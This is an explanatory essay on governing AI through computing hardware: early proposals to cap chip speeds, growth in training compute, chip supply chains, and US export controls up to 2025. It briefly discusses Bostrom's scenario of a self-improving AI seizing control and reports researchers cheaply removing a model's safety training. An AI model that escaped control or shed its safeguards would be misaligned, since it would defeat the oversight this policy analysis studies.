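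Hibbard had not expected chips to improve so much. He wrote that the technology behind Moore's law would probably run out at about 10¹² operations per second per chip. If it had, a machine at the proposed limit would still need a thousand chips, and inspectors could have concentrated on large facilities. With chips like the H100, they would have to visit every company and university laboratory that used even one or two for machine learning.

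Regulators could raise the limit as chips improved, but if Hibbard's guess was right, a higher limit would permit the machines that the rule was meant to stop. He chose N as the speed above which a machine might become much more intelligent than a person, and that speed does not rise because chips get cheaper. Better algorithms would require a lower limit, because they let a slower machine do the same work, as in his Novamente example. A fixed limit on capacity can therefore cover more and more ordinary equipment while dangerous work becomes possible below it.

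Speed is also an incomplete measure of what a machine can produce. A computer running at exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have taken about 18 years to perform the 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP DeepMind used to train Gopher. Hibbard's cap would in practice have prevented training on that scale, unless the developer could divide the work among several machines that each stayed below it. Running the finished model takes far less computation. At about 2 FLOP per parameter, Gopher needs 5.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the same computer could in principle process over 1,700 tokens a second. A limit on the total operations in a training run would not affect the owner of a single chip, but it would also become cheaper to reach as hardware improved.

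### Chip factories as a point of control

Between 2009 and 2012 Anthony Berglas developed his proposal to outlaw faster computers. It started from the same fear as the case against regulation, that once researchers came close to AGI, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish it. But making advanced chips took large investments, ultra-pure silicon, complex designs and precise machinery, and was "certainly not something that can be done in someone's garage". A moratorium on faster chips would therefore deprive AI projects of computing power without anyone having to find the programmers. Berglas compared fast processors to plutonium and asked whether people would welcome a cheap, safe car that ran on it, whereas Yudkowsky had used uranium-powered cars to support the opposite conclusion.

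Branwen found Berglas's paper only after writing *Slowing Moore's Law*, which quotes it in a note. He was interested in a different technology, whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it in detail on a computer. He cites estimates of the necessary speed that range from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, if a simplified model of groups of neurons is enough, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, if the simulation has to follow single molecules. If the trends of the time continued, supercomputers would reach the first figure by 2019 and the second by 2111.

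AGI built from scratch might need as much computing power as an emulation if it was equally inefficient, or far less if someone found algorithms that evolution had missed. Branwen concluded that powerful hardware made emulation more likely, while better software and mathematical insight made AGI more likely. Slower progress in chips would therefore reduce the chance that emulation came first.

Although Branwen had identified fabs as a point of control, the insight-driven view of AGI led him to treat them mainly as a way to delay emulation. A reader who feared AGI more than emulation had little reason to support the policy, because slower chips might let AGI arrive first. But if AGI also needs enormous computing power, Branwen's evidence about fabs applies to it directly.

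He asked only whether a policy of slowing chip progress could work, not whether anyone should adopt it. He expected a slowdown to make processors more expensive for poor countries and to cause deaths by delaying economic growth, and he did not try to show that avoiding emulation justified these harms.

Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and the number fell with each new generation of chips. Data from 2012 show 20 manufacturers using the old 130-nanometre process but only five making chips with the smaller features of 20 or 22 nanometres. A chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. One that the Taiwanese company TSMC was building in 2012 was estimated to cost more than $9.3 billion. Branwen cites "Moore's second law", which says the cost doubles every three or four years. His own figures from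 1998 to 2012 imply that it doubled in a little over five years, still much faster than inflation.

If governments restricted large chip factories, manufacturers might move to small ones. Branwen thought this would still serve the policy's purpose, because large factories make chips cheap. They spread huge fixed costs over many chips, and their staff get better with practice. Smaller factories would mean higher prices and slower progress.

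He also doubted that anyone could run a competitive fab in secret. A person can make methamphetamine in a bathroom, but one fab used 55 to 65 megawatts of electricity and needed special construction and a great deal of water. Terrorists could not disrupt the industry for long, he argued, because companies could afford to guard their sites and generate their own power. States had more means, including laws and armed forces, and the leading fabs all appeared to be in the United States or allied countries.

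Branwen's main precedent was nuclear weapons. Many people had expected them to spread widely, but 67 years after Hiroshima he counted only eight countries that had them, and the newer nuclear states had built comparatively crude bombs. He inferred that states can suppress the most advanced form of a technology more easily than older ones. To defeat a slowdown in chips, a rogue state would have to keep improving them at the old rate, as if North Korea had to double the power of its bombs every 18 months.

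The same history made Branwen doubt that states would use force. The United States had not attacked the Soviet nuclear programme when it alone had the bomb, although that danger was much clearer than any danger from chips. He was almost certain that no country would ever attack fabs to delay AGI. He also thought China was very unlikely to join an agreement, because its government depended on economic growth and regarded international agreements as tools of its rivals. The architect of China's Loongson processor expected the processor to catch up with Intel's in about 20 years, so leading fabs might be in China by the time emulation became possible.

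Branwen kept revising the essay, and its present text mixes his 2012 argument with later evidence, including a 2017 estimate that a 7-nanometre fab would cost $10 billion to $12 billion. He also added a 13-minute power cut in 2019 at a fab run by Toshiba and Western Digital, which reduced the world's flash-memory output that quarter by about 16 percent. He tracked the price of hard drives after floods in Thailand in October 2011 hit a quarter of the world's capacity to make them. Before the floods, the price of a given amount of storage had halved about every year. He predicted that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014, assuming that prices would start halving again from their higher level, but it bought 33.

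### Objections to slowing Moore's law

Readers raised several objections to the essay online in 2012. One argued that a temporary shortage showed nothing about lasting costs. This reader predicted that hard-drive prices would return to their old trend by 2013, because research had continued during the floods, and that investors would replace a destroyed factory whenever they expected a good return. The price forecast was wrong. The backup company Backblaze did not return to its lowest pre-flood cost per gigabyte until September 2013, and costs then fell more slowly than before. But hard-drive makers were also merging, and customers were switching from desktop computers to tablets, so the floods may explain only part of the slowdown. The point about investors still holds, so a lasting slowdown would require a policy that kept reducing the expected profit from new fabs.

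Another reader thought that fabs cost little compared with what customers would pay for chips. In this reader's view, wealthy buyers would accept prices ten times higher if they had no alternative, and their money could support further progress. Branwen replied that a tenfold rise would be catastrophic for data centres, and that the most expensive Intel processor he could find cost only about $1,050, which suggested that few people would pay more. The reader answered that competition from cheaper processors kept prices down. If so, making fabs more expensive would do little to stop progress, and a government would have to restrict what the fabs produced.

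Some readers doubted that emulation was worth delaying. One argued that engineered machine intelligence would arrive first anyway, because it already had industrial uses and much more funding, while nobody could yet emulate a flatworm. In an October 2013 discussion of *Slowing Moore's Law* on Hacker News, a technology forum, a commenter complained that the essay's roughly 8,000 words depended on a single vague sentence about the dangers of emulation. The original summary mentioned attacks on fabs, which put off other readers before they reached the argument, and some mistook the essay for a defence of terrorism. Branwen changed the title and rewrote the summary to refer to regulation.

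The political objection was the hardest to answer. Countries had made little progress together on carbon emissions, and any country that kept improving its chips while others stopped would gain an economic and military advantage. The strongest states had an interest in enforcing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it placed no controls on the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, whereas a halt to Moore's law would restrict the leading chip producers. Branwen replied that people had expected non-proliferation to fail too, and that a country without foreign suppliers might need decades to master the hundreds of specialised steps in making an advanced chip. He explained how the leading producers could hold other countries back, but not why they would stop improving their own chips.

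## How scaling tied AI progress to chips, power and money

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet in a yearly contest for programs that label photographs. Its error rate was below 25 percent, which no entry had achieved in the previous two years. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the result as a common marker of the field's turn to neural networks. AlexNet's makers had trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games, which fits McGinnis's remark about research in a garage. About five years later, the largest training runs used some 300,000 times as much computation.

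### The growth of training compute

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured this growth in OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), a blog post. Where a research paper described a network fully, they counted the operations in its training. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, which is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. They usually assumed a third. For AlexNet, with 5.5 days of training (475,200 seconds), the calculation is:

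2 cards × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 475,200 s × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The operation count came to 4.7 × 10¹⁷, an estimate intended to be accurate only to within a factor of two or three. One H100 at 40 percent utilisation could do the same work in about 21 minutes.

The post's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs up to DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase over the whole period. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records that the first version of the post gave 3.5 months. OpenAI later extended the series back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. So when Joy, Yudkowsky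 and McGinnis were writing, AI experiments were growing no faster than chips were improving, and a researcher could roughly keep up by replacing an old computer with a new one.

AI projects used more computing power after 2012 partly because chips improved but mainly, according to OpenAI, because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most projects used between one and eight graphics processors until 2014, and large ones used 10 to 100 over the next two years. One later project ran 800 for four weeks. This matters to regulators because thousands of chips need a building, a power supply and a large budget, while a faster chip fits in the same case as the old one.

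Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, so their trend describes the largest projects rather than AI research in general. They also listed important work that needed very little compute. The original transformer, for example, took 0.089 petaFLOP/s-days, or about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An H100 at 40 percent utilisation could do that in a little over five hours. A small team could still have the crucial idea, as the insight-driven view held, but it could no longer afford to build the most capable system that the idea made possible.

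Growth at that rate could not last long. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and that the world's yearly hardware budget was $1 trillion. Starting from $5 million, tenfold yearly growth in computing would use up that entire budget in a little over five years, unless chips became much cheaper.

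Growth in training compute did slow, but it remained much faster than Moore's law. Sastry and colleagues cite data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, showing that training compute doubled every 5.6 months between 2010 and March 2023, growing by a factor of about 350 million. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, growing by a factor of 37 to 90 over the same period, so developers had to spend more to make up the difference. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports an Epoch analysis that attributes about 40 percent of the growth in training compute to more chips, 33 percent to longer training and 27 percent to better chips.

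Epoch estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers have since become more secretive, and there are no reliable public estimates for the closed models of 2026. If the compute used in the largest training runs had kept doubling every six months after GPT-4, it would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 and reached about 2.6 × 10²⁷ by late 2026, but this is only an extrapolation.

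### Why regulators began to look at hardware

A year before OpenAI's post, Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, had arrived at hardware from a different direction. He wanted to refute Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which warned that a machine able to improve itself might become vastly more intelligent in a short time and take control of the world. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further improvements:

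dI/dt = O/R

If a system puts part of its own intelligence I into the effort O, and the recalcitrance R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall pointed out that R might rise too, for instance because the system makes the easy improvements first. If O and R both rise in proportion to I, the growth rate approaches a constant, and intelligence increases linearly instead of exploding.

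To find out whether R would rise, Benthall considered one task, prediction, which he took to be part of any useful intelligence. He modelled it with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis using data. A predictor can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better assumptions, though it has no intelligent way to choose them without data. Or it can gather more informative data, which requires interacting with the outside world. A system that only rewrites its own program will therefore run out of improvements and then need faster hardware and better data.

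Benthall inferred that regulators of computing hardware and data storage might matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms. This bears on the old argument that one defector defeats a ban, which was strongest for people who expected a hard takeoff. If an AI has to acquire hardware to grow, other people have time to notice and can withhold the hardware.

The reasoning shows that limits exist, but not how far away they are. A program that uses its hardware at a thousandth of its possible efficiency could become a thousand times faster without another chip. Benthall conceded that he had no decisive argument against an intelligence explosion. He also wrote of "generic computing hardware", which Yudkowsky had thought nobody could control because it was in watches and dishwashers.

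Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, noted that machine learning was moving from general-purpose processors to specialised ones, which were produced by a complicated international supply chain. Earlier reports on AI and society had mentioned computing power only as one of the reasons for recent progress. Hwang argued that the details of the hardware also affected who could build AI and who could govern it. He described hardware as "more centralized, more able to be monitored" than software and data, and suggested export controls, trade policy and industrial subsidies as ways to use this.

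Hwang also noticed that developers could sometimes replace data with compute. A robot can practise in a simulated world, and a game-playing program can produce its own examples by playing against itself. Where this works, a company with little data but many chips can enter a new market, and chips become a more important point of control. But Hwang warned that the advantage "may not be permanent". New methods might let machines learn from fewer examples, and anyone who feared losing access to chips would have a reason to invest in them.

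### How AI chips are made

From 2019, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, examined the chip supply chain in detail. It was more interested in rivalry between the United States and China than in AGI. In CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms were poor targets for controls, which left hardware. They estimated that AI chips were tens to thousands of times more efficient than general-purpose processors at AI work. A thousandfold gain in efficiency equalled 26 years of improvement under Moore's law. Using older AI chips instead of the newest ones would raise the cost of a leading project at least tenfold, mostly through electricity. Regulators could therefore restrict the newest AI chips without restricting computers in general.

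The most specialised step in making these chips is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows very fine patterns. The Dutch company ASML makes all of them, after decades of development that cost billions of dollars. Some analysts think manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV, but much less efficiently. In CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (December 2019), Khan called lithography equipment the main choke point in China's supply of AI chips. He listed the machines that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers as secondary choke points, and thought China very unlikely to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years.

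In 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, where manufacturers make chips that other companies design. Samsung had the rest, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected. Branwen had counted five companies at the leading edge in 2012, so the concentration he described had increased.

Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, according to estimates from 2021 and 2023. It designs its chips but depends on TSMC to make them, and chip designers in turn depend on specialised software that comes mainly from US firms. An AI chip also needs fast memory, because it would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. In the most advanced products, this high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly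 all of it.

The finished chips go into data centres. Most AI developers rent their computing power, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China. By comparison, between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use products that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, tries to control. The market shares given here date from 2020 to 2023, so the exact percentages may have changed.

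*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) concluded that China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced fabs if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands withheld equipment. China would then have to keep importing chips, and the exporting countries could refuse to supply particular users or uses. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* said that control of chip production would also let the United States and its allies ensure that people developed technologies like AI safely and ethically. That assumes the countries in control will themselves be careful. Like Branwen's essay, CSET's work also gives the leading chip-producing countries little reason to restrain their own companies.

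Researchers concerned with more distant risks had been working on related questions. Khan drew part of his analysis from Allan Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding, who had studied what makes goods strategically important: few suppliers, steady demand, and buyers and sellers who cannot adjust quickly. In *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, Dafoe had treated superhuman AI within decades as a serious possibility. In 2024, several GovAI researchers took leading roles in writing the report by Sastry and colleagues, which developed these ideas about chips into a general case for compute governance.

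### What a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs

A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The number of chips for a run of that size follows from the speed of each chip, its utilisation and the length of the run. Suppose a developer uses H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with 40 percent utilisation, for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds):

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

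A single H100 would need about 7,900 years to complete the training run. A developer hoping to attract less attention could use 8,000 chips for a year, but with 1,000 chips the run would take nearly eight years, and competitors would have built better models long before it finished.

A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The whole cluster would draw about 37 megawatts, before counting cooling, storage and the network between the servers. That is well over half of what the fab in Branwen's essay used. Over 100 days, it comes to about 89 gigawatt-hours. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. An inspector trying to find this cluster could start with that fairly short list, although a smaller site could also hold it.

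The run takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $5.60 an hour, a 2023 price for customers who committed to three years, the rent would be about $390 million. Sastry and colleagues give a minimum of $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, but the calculation in their footnote uses the much smaller number of operations for GPT-4, at 30 percent utilisation. The same calculation with 10²⁶ operations gives about $520 million. Rental prices change quickly, and each $1 change in the hourly price changes the bill by $69 million. Even at $1 an hour, almost no university laboratory could afford the run.

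If the six-month doubling had continued to late 2026, the largest run would need about 740,000 H100s for 100 days and more than 900 megawatts of power. In practice a developer would use newer chips, which do more computation per watt, and might train for longer.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They rated each input, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on all four properties:

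| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but most are easy to defend. Large clusters are detectable because they occupy buildings the size of several football fields, which need planning permission and connections to the power grid. A dataset or a new algorithm can be stored on a laptop without outsiders knowing. An owner might, however, hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Most large data centres also do ordinary computing, so a satellite picture does not show whether anyone is training AI inside.

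A good is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and nobody else can use it while one customer is using its full capacity. Data and algorithms are excludable only until someone publishes them, because deleting the original leaves the copies in place. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. A government can punish copying, but mostly within its own jurisdiction.

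Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and the rate at which they exchange data. Researchers can also count the words in a dataset, but a small, carefully chosen dataset may be more useful than a large one. Nobody has a good measure of talent. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and some fields over others.

Concentration makes the other three properties more useful. A government that wanted a record of every advanced AI chip could begin with a few manufacturers, whereas data comes from millions of people and organisations. New suppliers also face high barriers to entry, so a buyer refused by the existing ones cannot quickly find another.

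Sastry and colleagues think that regulating only finished AI systems, as regulators do with most products, would be inadequate for the worst risks, because each copy of a model needs little compute to run, and thieves or foreign governments could obtain copies. A single use might also cause far more harm than its scale suggests. If someone used a model to design a pathogen, for instance, the design could spread after the model had been shut down. Developers still need a large cluster for training, so an authority has the best chance of finding a project at that stage.

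### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

The report by Sastry and colleagues describes three ways governments could use compute. One is visibility, or knowing who is developing advanced AI. Developers and cloud companies could report large training runs, and manufacturers could enter each AI chip in an international register. Better information might also calm a race between states. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created pressure in the United States to build more.

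Allocation means changing who has compute and what they do with it. A government can give researchers time on public computers, or favour projects, such as cybersecurity, that defend against risks. It can also withhold chips from a rival. Countries might pool their resources in one large project.

Enforcement means preventing or stopping uses that break the rules. A cloud company could refuse a large job until the customer had passed a safety audit. Manufacturers could limit the connections between chips so that nobody could join many of them into one powerful machine, an idea similar to Hibbard's chips that would stop working in uninspected clusters. In the most ambitious scheme, a very large training run would start only after several parties had approved it with digital signatures. Some nuclear weapons have comparable locks that require more than one authorised person. The authors disagreed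 about which of these policies, if any, were desirable, and described many as sketches that needed further research.

### The authors' cautions

The report, whose authors came from universities, research groups and OpenAI, devotes a long chapter to the dangers of compute governance. Records of what people compute can reveal private matters and trade secrets. A regulator that collected details of every leading training run would also become an attractive target for spies, and a leak could spread the capabilities the regulator was trying to contain. Sastry and colleagues suggest collecting as little information as possible. To check whether a customer is buying enough compute for a large training run, a cloud company needs only information it already has, such as the number and type of chips and the hours of use.

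The paper also warns about concentrated power. An authority that could switch off chips could do so to harm political opponents, and a hacker who gained control of the switch could disable much of an economy. Large companies might persuade the regulator to write rules that keep smaller competitors out. Requiring several parties to approve each training run would make reckless action harder but also let any one of them block useful work. The paper recommends legal safeguards such as judicial review and whistleblower protection, but these would restrain a government only if it already respected its courts.

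Compute governance would also miss some dangerous systems. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task after training on fewer than 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the estimated total for GPT-4. A harmful biological model might need no more than that. Changing a finished model can take even less computing power. With $200 and a single graphics processor, researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a language model whose parameters Meta had published. The altered model complied with the vast majority of harmful requests.

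The controls also weaken over time, because chips get cheaper and developers need less compute for the same result. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models should still require very large clusters, as long as more compute keeps producing better models. Regulators could then still monitor the most advanced work, but older dangerous capabilities would spread to more people. Better methods for splitting a training run among distant sites would make even the largest projects harder to find. The controls could also speed up their own weakening by giving the people they restrict a reason to smuggle chips, improve their algorithms or build a separate supply chain.

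To limit the harm to everyone else, Sastry and colleagues would control only data-centre AI chips and industrial-scale computing, and would review the controls at least once a year. They estimate that these chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The early objection that computers are too common to regulate is weak against such a narrow rule. But someone might eventually link enough gaming processors together to do the same work. Rather than have governments respond by controlling every gaming computer, Sastry and colleagues would prefer that developers use the large, regulated clusters to prepare defences, such as better cybersecurity, before dangerous capabilities reach ordinary machines.

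## Export controls, from 1990s supercomputers to AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for selling the most powerful AI chips to China. This is the most direct test so far of whether a government can control AI through hardware. The US government also restricted exports of fast computers in the 1990s, to try to keep supercomputers away from foreign weapons programmes. It raised the speed above which the restrictions applied almost a thousandfold in ten years, as ordinary computers caught up.

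### Computer exports in the 1990s

During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, explains that supercomputers were fairly simple to control then because only a few existed and US firms made almost all of them. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed to coordinate their supercomputer sales to other countries. They worried that a country with data from past nuclear tests could use a fast computer to simulate new ones, and so improve its weapons with fewer real tests.

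The US rules rated each computer in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The score was the machine's top speed on paper. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by the auditing agency of Congress, cautioned that it did not show how well a machine would run any particular program. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a limit, which rose as follows:

| Year | Limit (MTOPS) |
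|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for others |
| February 2000 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for others |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Exporters needed no licence to sell to Canada, Japan or Western Europe, and could sell almost nothing to Iran or North Korea. The later figures in the table are for a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

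The export limit doubled about once a year on average, faster than Moore's law, but it barely kept ahead of the market. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned a study of this problem from Stanford University. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart looked for two levels of performance. The lower level was the performance of the best computers a government could not keep from foreign buyers. A computer was hard to control if it was small, cheap, sold in large numbers by dealers, and upgradable without the manufacturer's help. The upper level was the performance that important military programs needed. Controls made sense only for computers between the two levels, and would no longer make sense if the lower level overtook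 the upper one. The study concluded that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls.

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the US Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials said they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they could control, without considering what a foreign army might do with the computers. The administration had justified the limit by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would perform at about 190,000 MTOPS, would soon be widely available. That prediction came from the computer industry, which wanted the higher limit. The administration named ten manufacturers, but when GAO contacted them in May 2002, it found that only one was making such a server.

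Officials also disagreed about clusters. The State Department held that governments could no longer control fast computers, because a buyer could link many slower ones together. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine, and GAO added that home-made clusters took a lot of manual work to run. Large AI training runs now use thousands of linked chips, so State was right in the long run, although the links have to be very fast.

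Enforcement was weak. Russia evaded the licence requirement and installed 16 IBM computers at Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial centre. A Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute, which had allegedly bought it from a dealer in Hong Kong. US officials were supposed to inspect exported machines, but China decided when they could visit, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding. GAO had also pointed out in 1998 that an inspector could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner used it for.

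In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries that had replaced CoCom, approved a new measure of computer performance called adjusted peak performance. It counts additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, and expresses the result in weighted teraflops, or trillions of FLOP/s adjusted for the type of processor. The United States adopted it in 2006, with a limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops for countries such as China. Numbers of 64 bits suit simulations of weather or nuclear explosions, but AI chips mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so adjusted peak performance would later be a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for AI.

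### The rules of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, set out a much broader policy in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). On 7 October 2022, the bureau restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers that contained them, and equipment for making them. It also restricted ordinary parts if the seller knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer.

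A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits. The first was a performance score, which multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

score = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The limit was a score of 4,800. Because the score multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, a manufacturer can't change it by choosing a different number format. A typical AI chip performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its score is the same for both.

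The second limit was on the interconnect, the links through which a chip exchanges data with other chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the limit as 600 gigabytes per second in total, excluding links to memory. This addressed the old question about clusters, because a chip that is fast on its own but has slow links can spend much of its time waiting for data when thousands of chips train one model together. The chip limits applied only to China, and BIS said it would refuse licences by default.

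The controls on equipment were meant to stop China from making equivalent chips. They covered tools and parts for Chinese fabs that made advanced memory or advanced processors, roughly those at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation and below. US citizens and residents also needed permission to help such fabs. Because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, controlling only exports from the United States would have achieved little, so BIS also claimed authority over certain chips made abroad with US technology or tools. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the essential equipment, introduced their own restrictions in 2023.

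### Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20

Nvidia soon began selling China the A800 and the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same arithmetic speed on 16-bit numbers but slower links. The licence requirement applied only to chips that reached both limits, so slowing the links was enough to avoid it.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits | Over the 2023 limits |
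|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, exceeded the limit of 4,800 by only 4 percent, so BIS had evidently set the limit to cover that chip and everything faster. But the H800, which Nvidia released in March 2023, scored more than three times the limit, and Chinese companies could still buy it legally for about seven months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later trained its best-known models on H800s.

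On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect limit and relied on a chip's computing performance. A score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. BIS officials said the purpose was to reinforce the 2022 controls on chips "critical for military advantage". The amendments also extended the licence requirement beyond China to other countries of concern, according to Berkeley Lab's guidance to researchers.

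BIS added a second test, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have sold small, low-scoring chips for buyers to combine. The main density limit was 5.92, for chips scoring at least 1,600. Exporters also had to report some less powerful chips below that limit to BIS in advance. These were chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

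Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with these rules. Its score of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold, and its area of 814 square millimetres gives it a density of about 2.9, just below the 3.2 threshold. Its rated arithmetic speed is 15 percent of an H100's. To replace the 29,000 H100s that could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a developer would need about 194,000 H20s. A rule based only on arithmetic restricted training more than inference, for which the difference between the two chips is much smaller. A chip running a finished model often spends more time fetching parameters from memory than doing arithmetic, and the H20 has faster memory than the H100.

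In December 2024, BIS put controls on high-bandwidth memory itself, which China also needed for its own AI chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the return of the H20

In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and added controls on the parameters of some AI models. Close allies would have faced few restrictions. Most other countries would have faced limits on chip imports, partly to stop them from passing chips on to China. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a company in one of these countries could have received up to 1,700 H100s a year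 under an exception for small orders, a rate at which collecting 29,000 would have taken about 17 years.

Chip companies and several allied governments objected to the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS did not remove most of the rule from its regulations until November 2026, so for eighteen months exporters could not be sure which parts still described official policy.

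In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia recorded a charge of $5.5 billion. China had once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In July the government said it would grant the licences, but by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, and sales did not recover.

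### H200 sales to China

In December 2025, after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has much faster memory. Its score of 15,824 is more than three times the limit of 4,800 and nearly seven times the H20's score.

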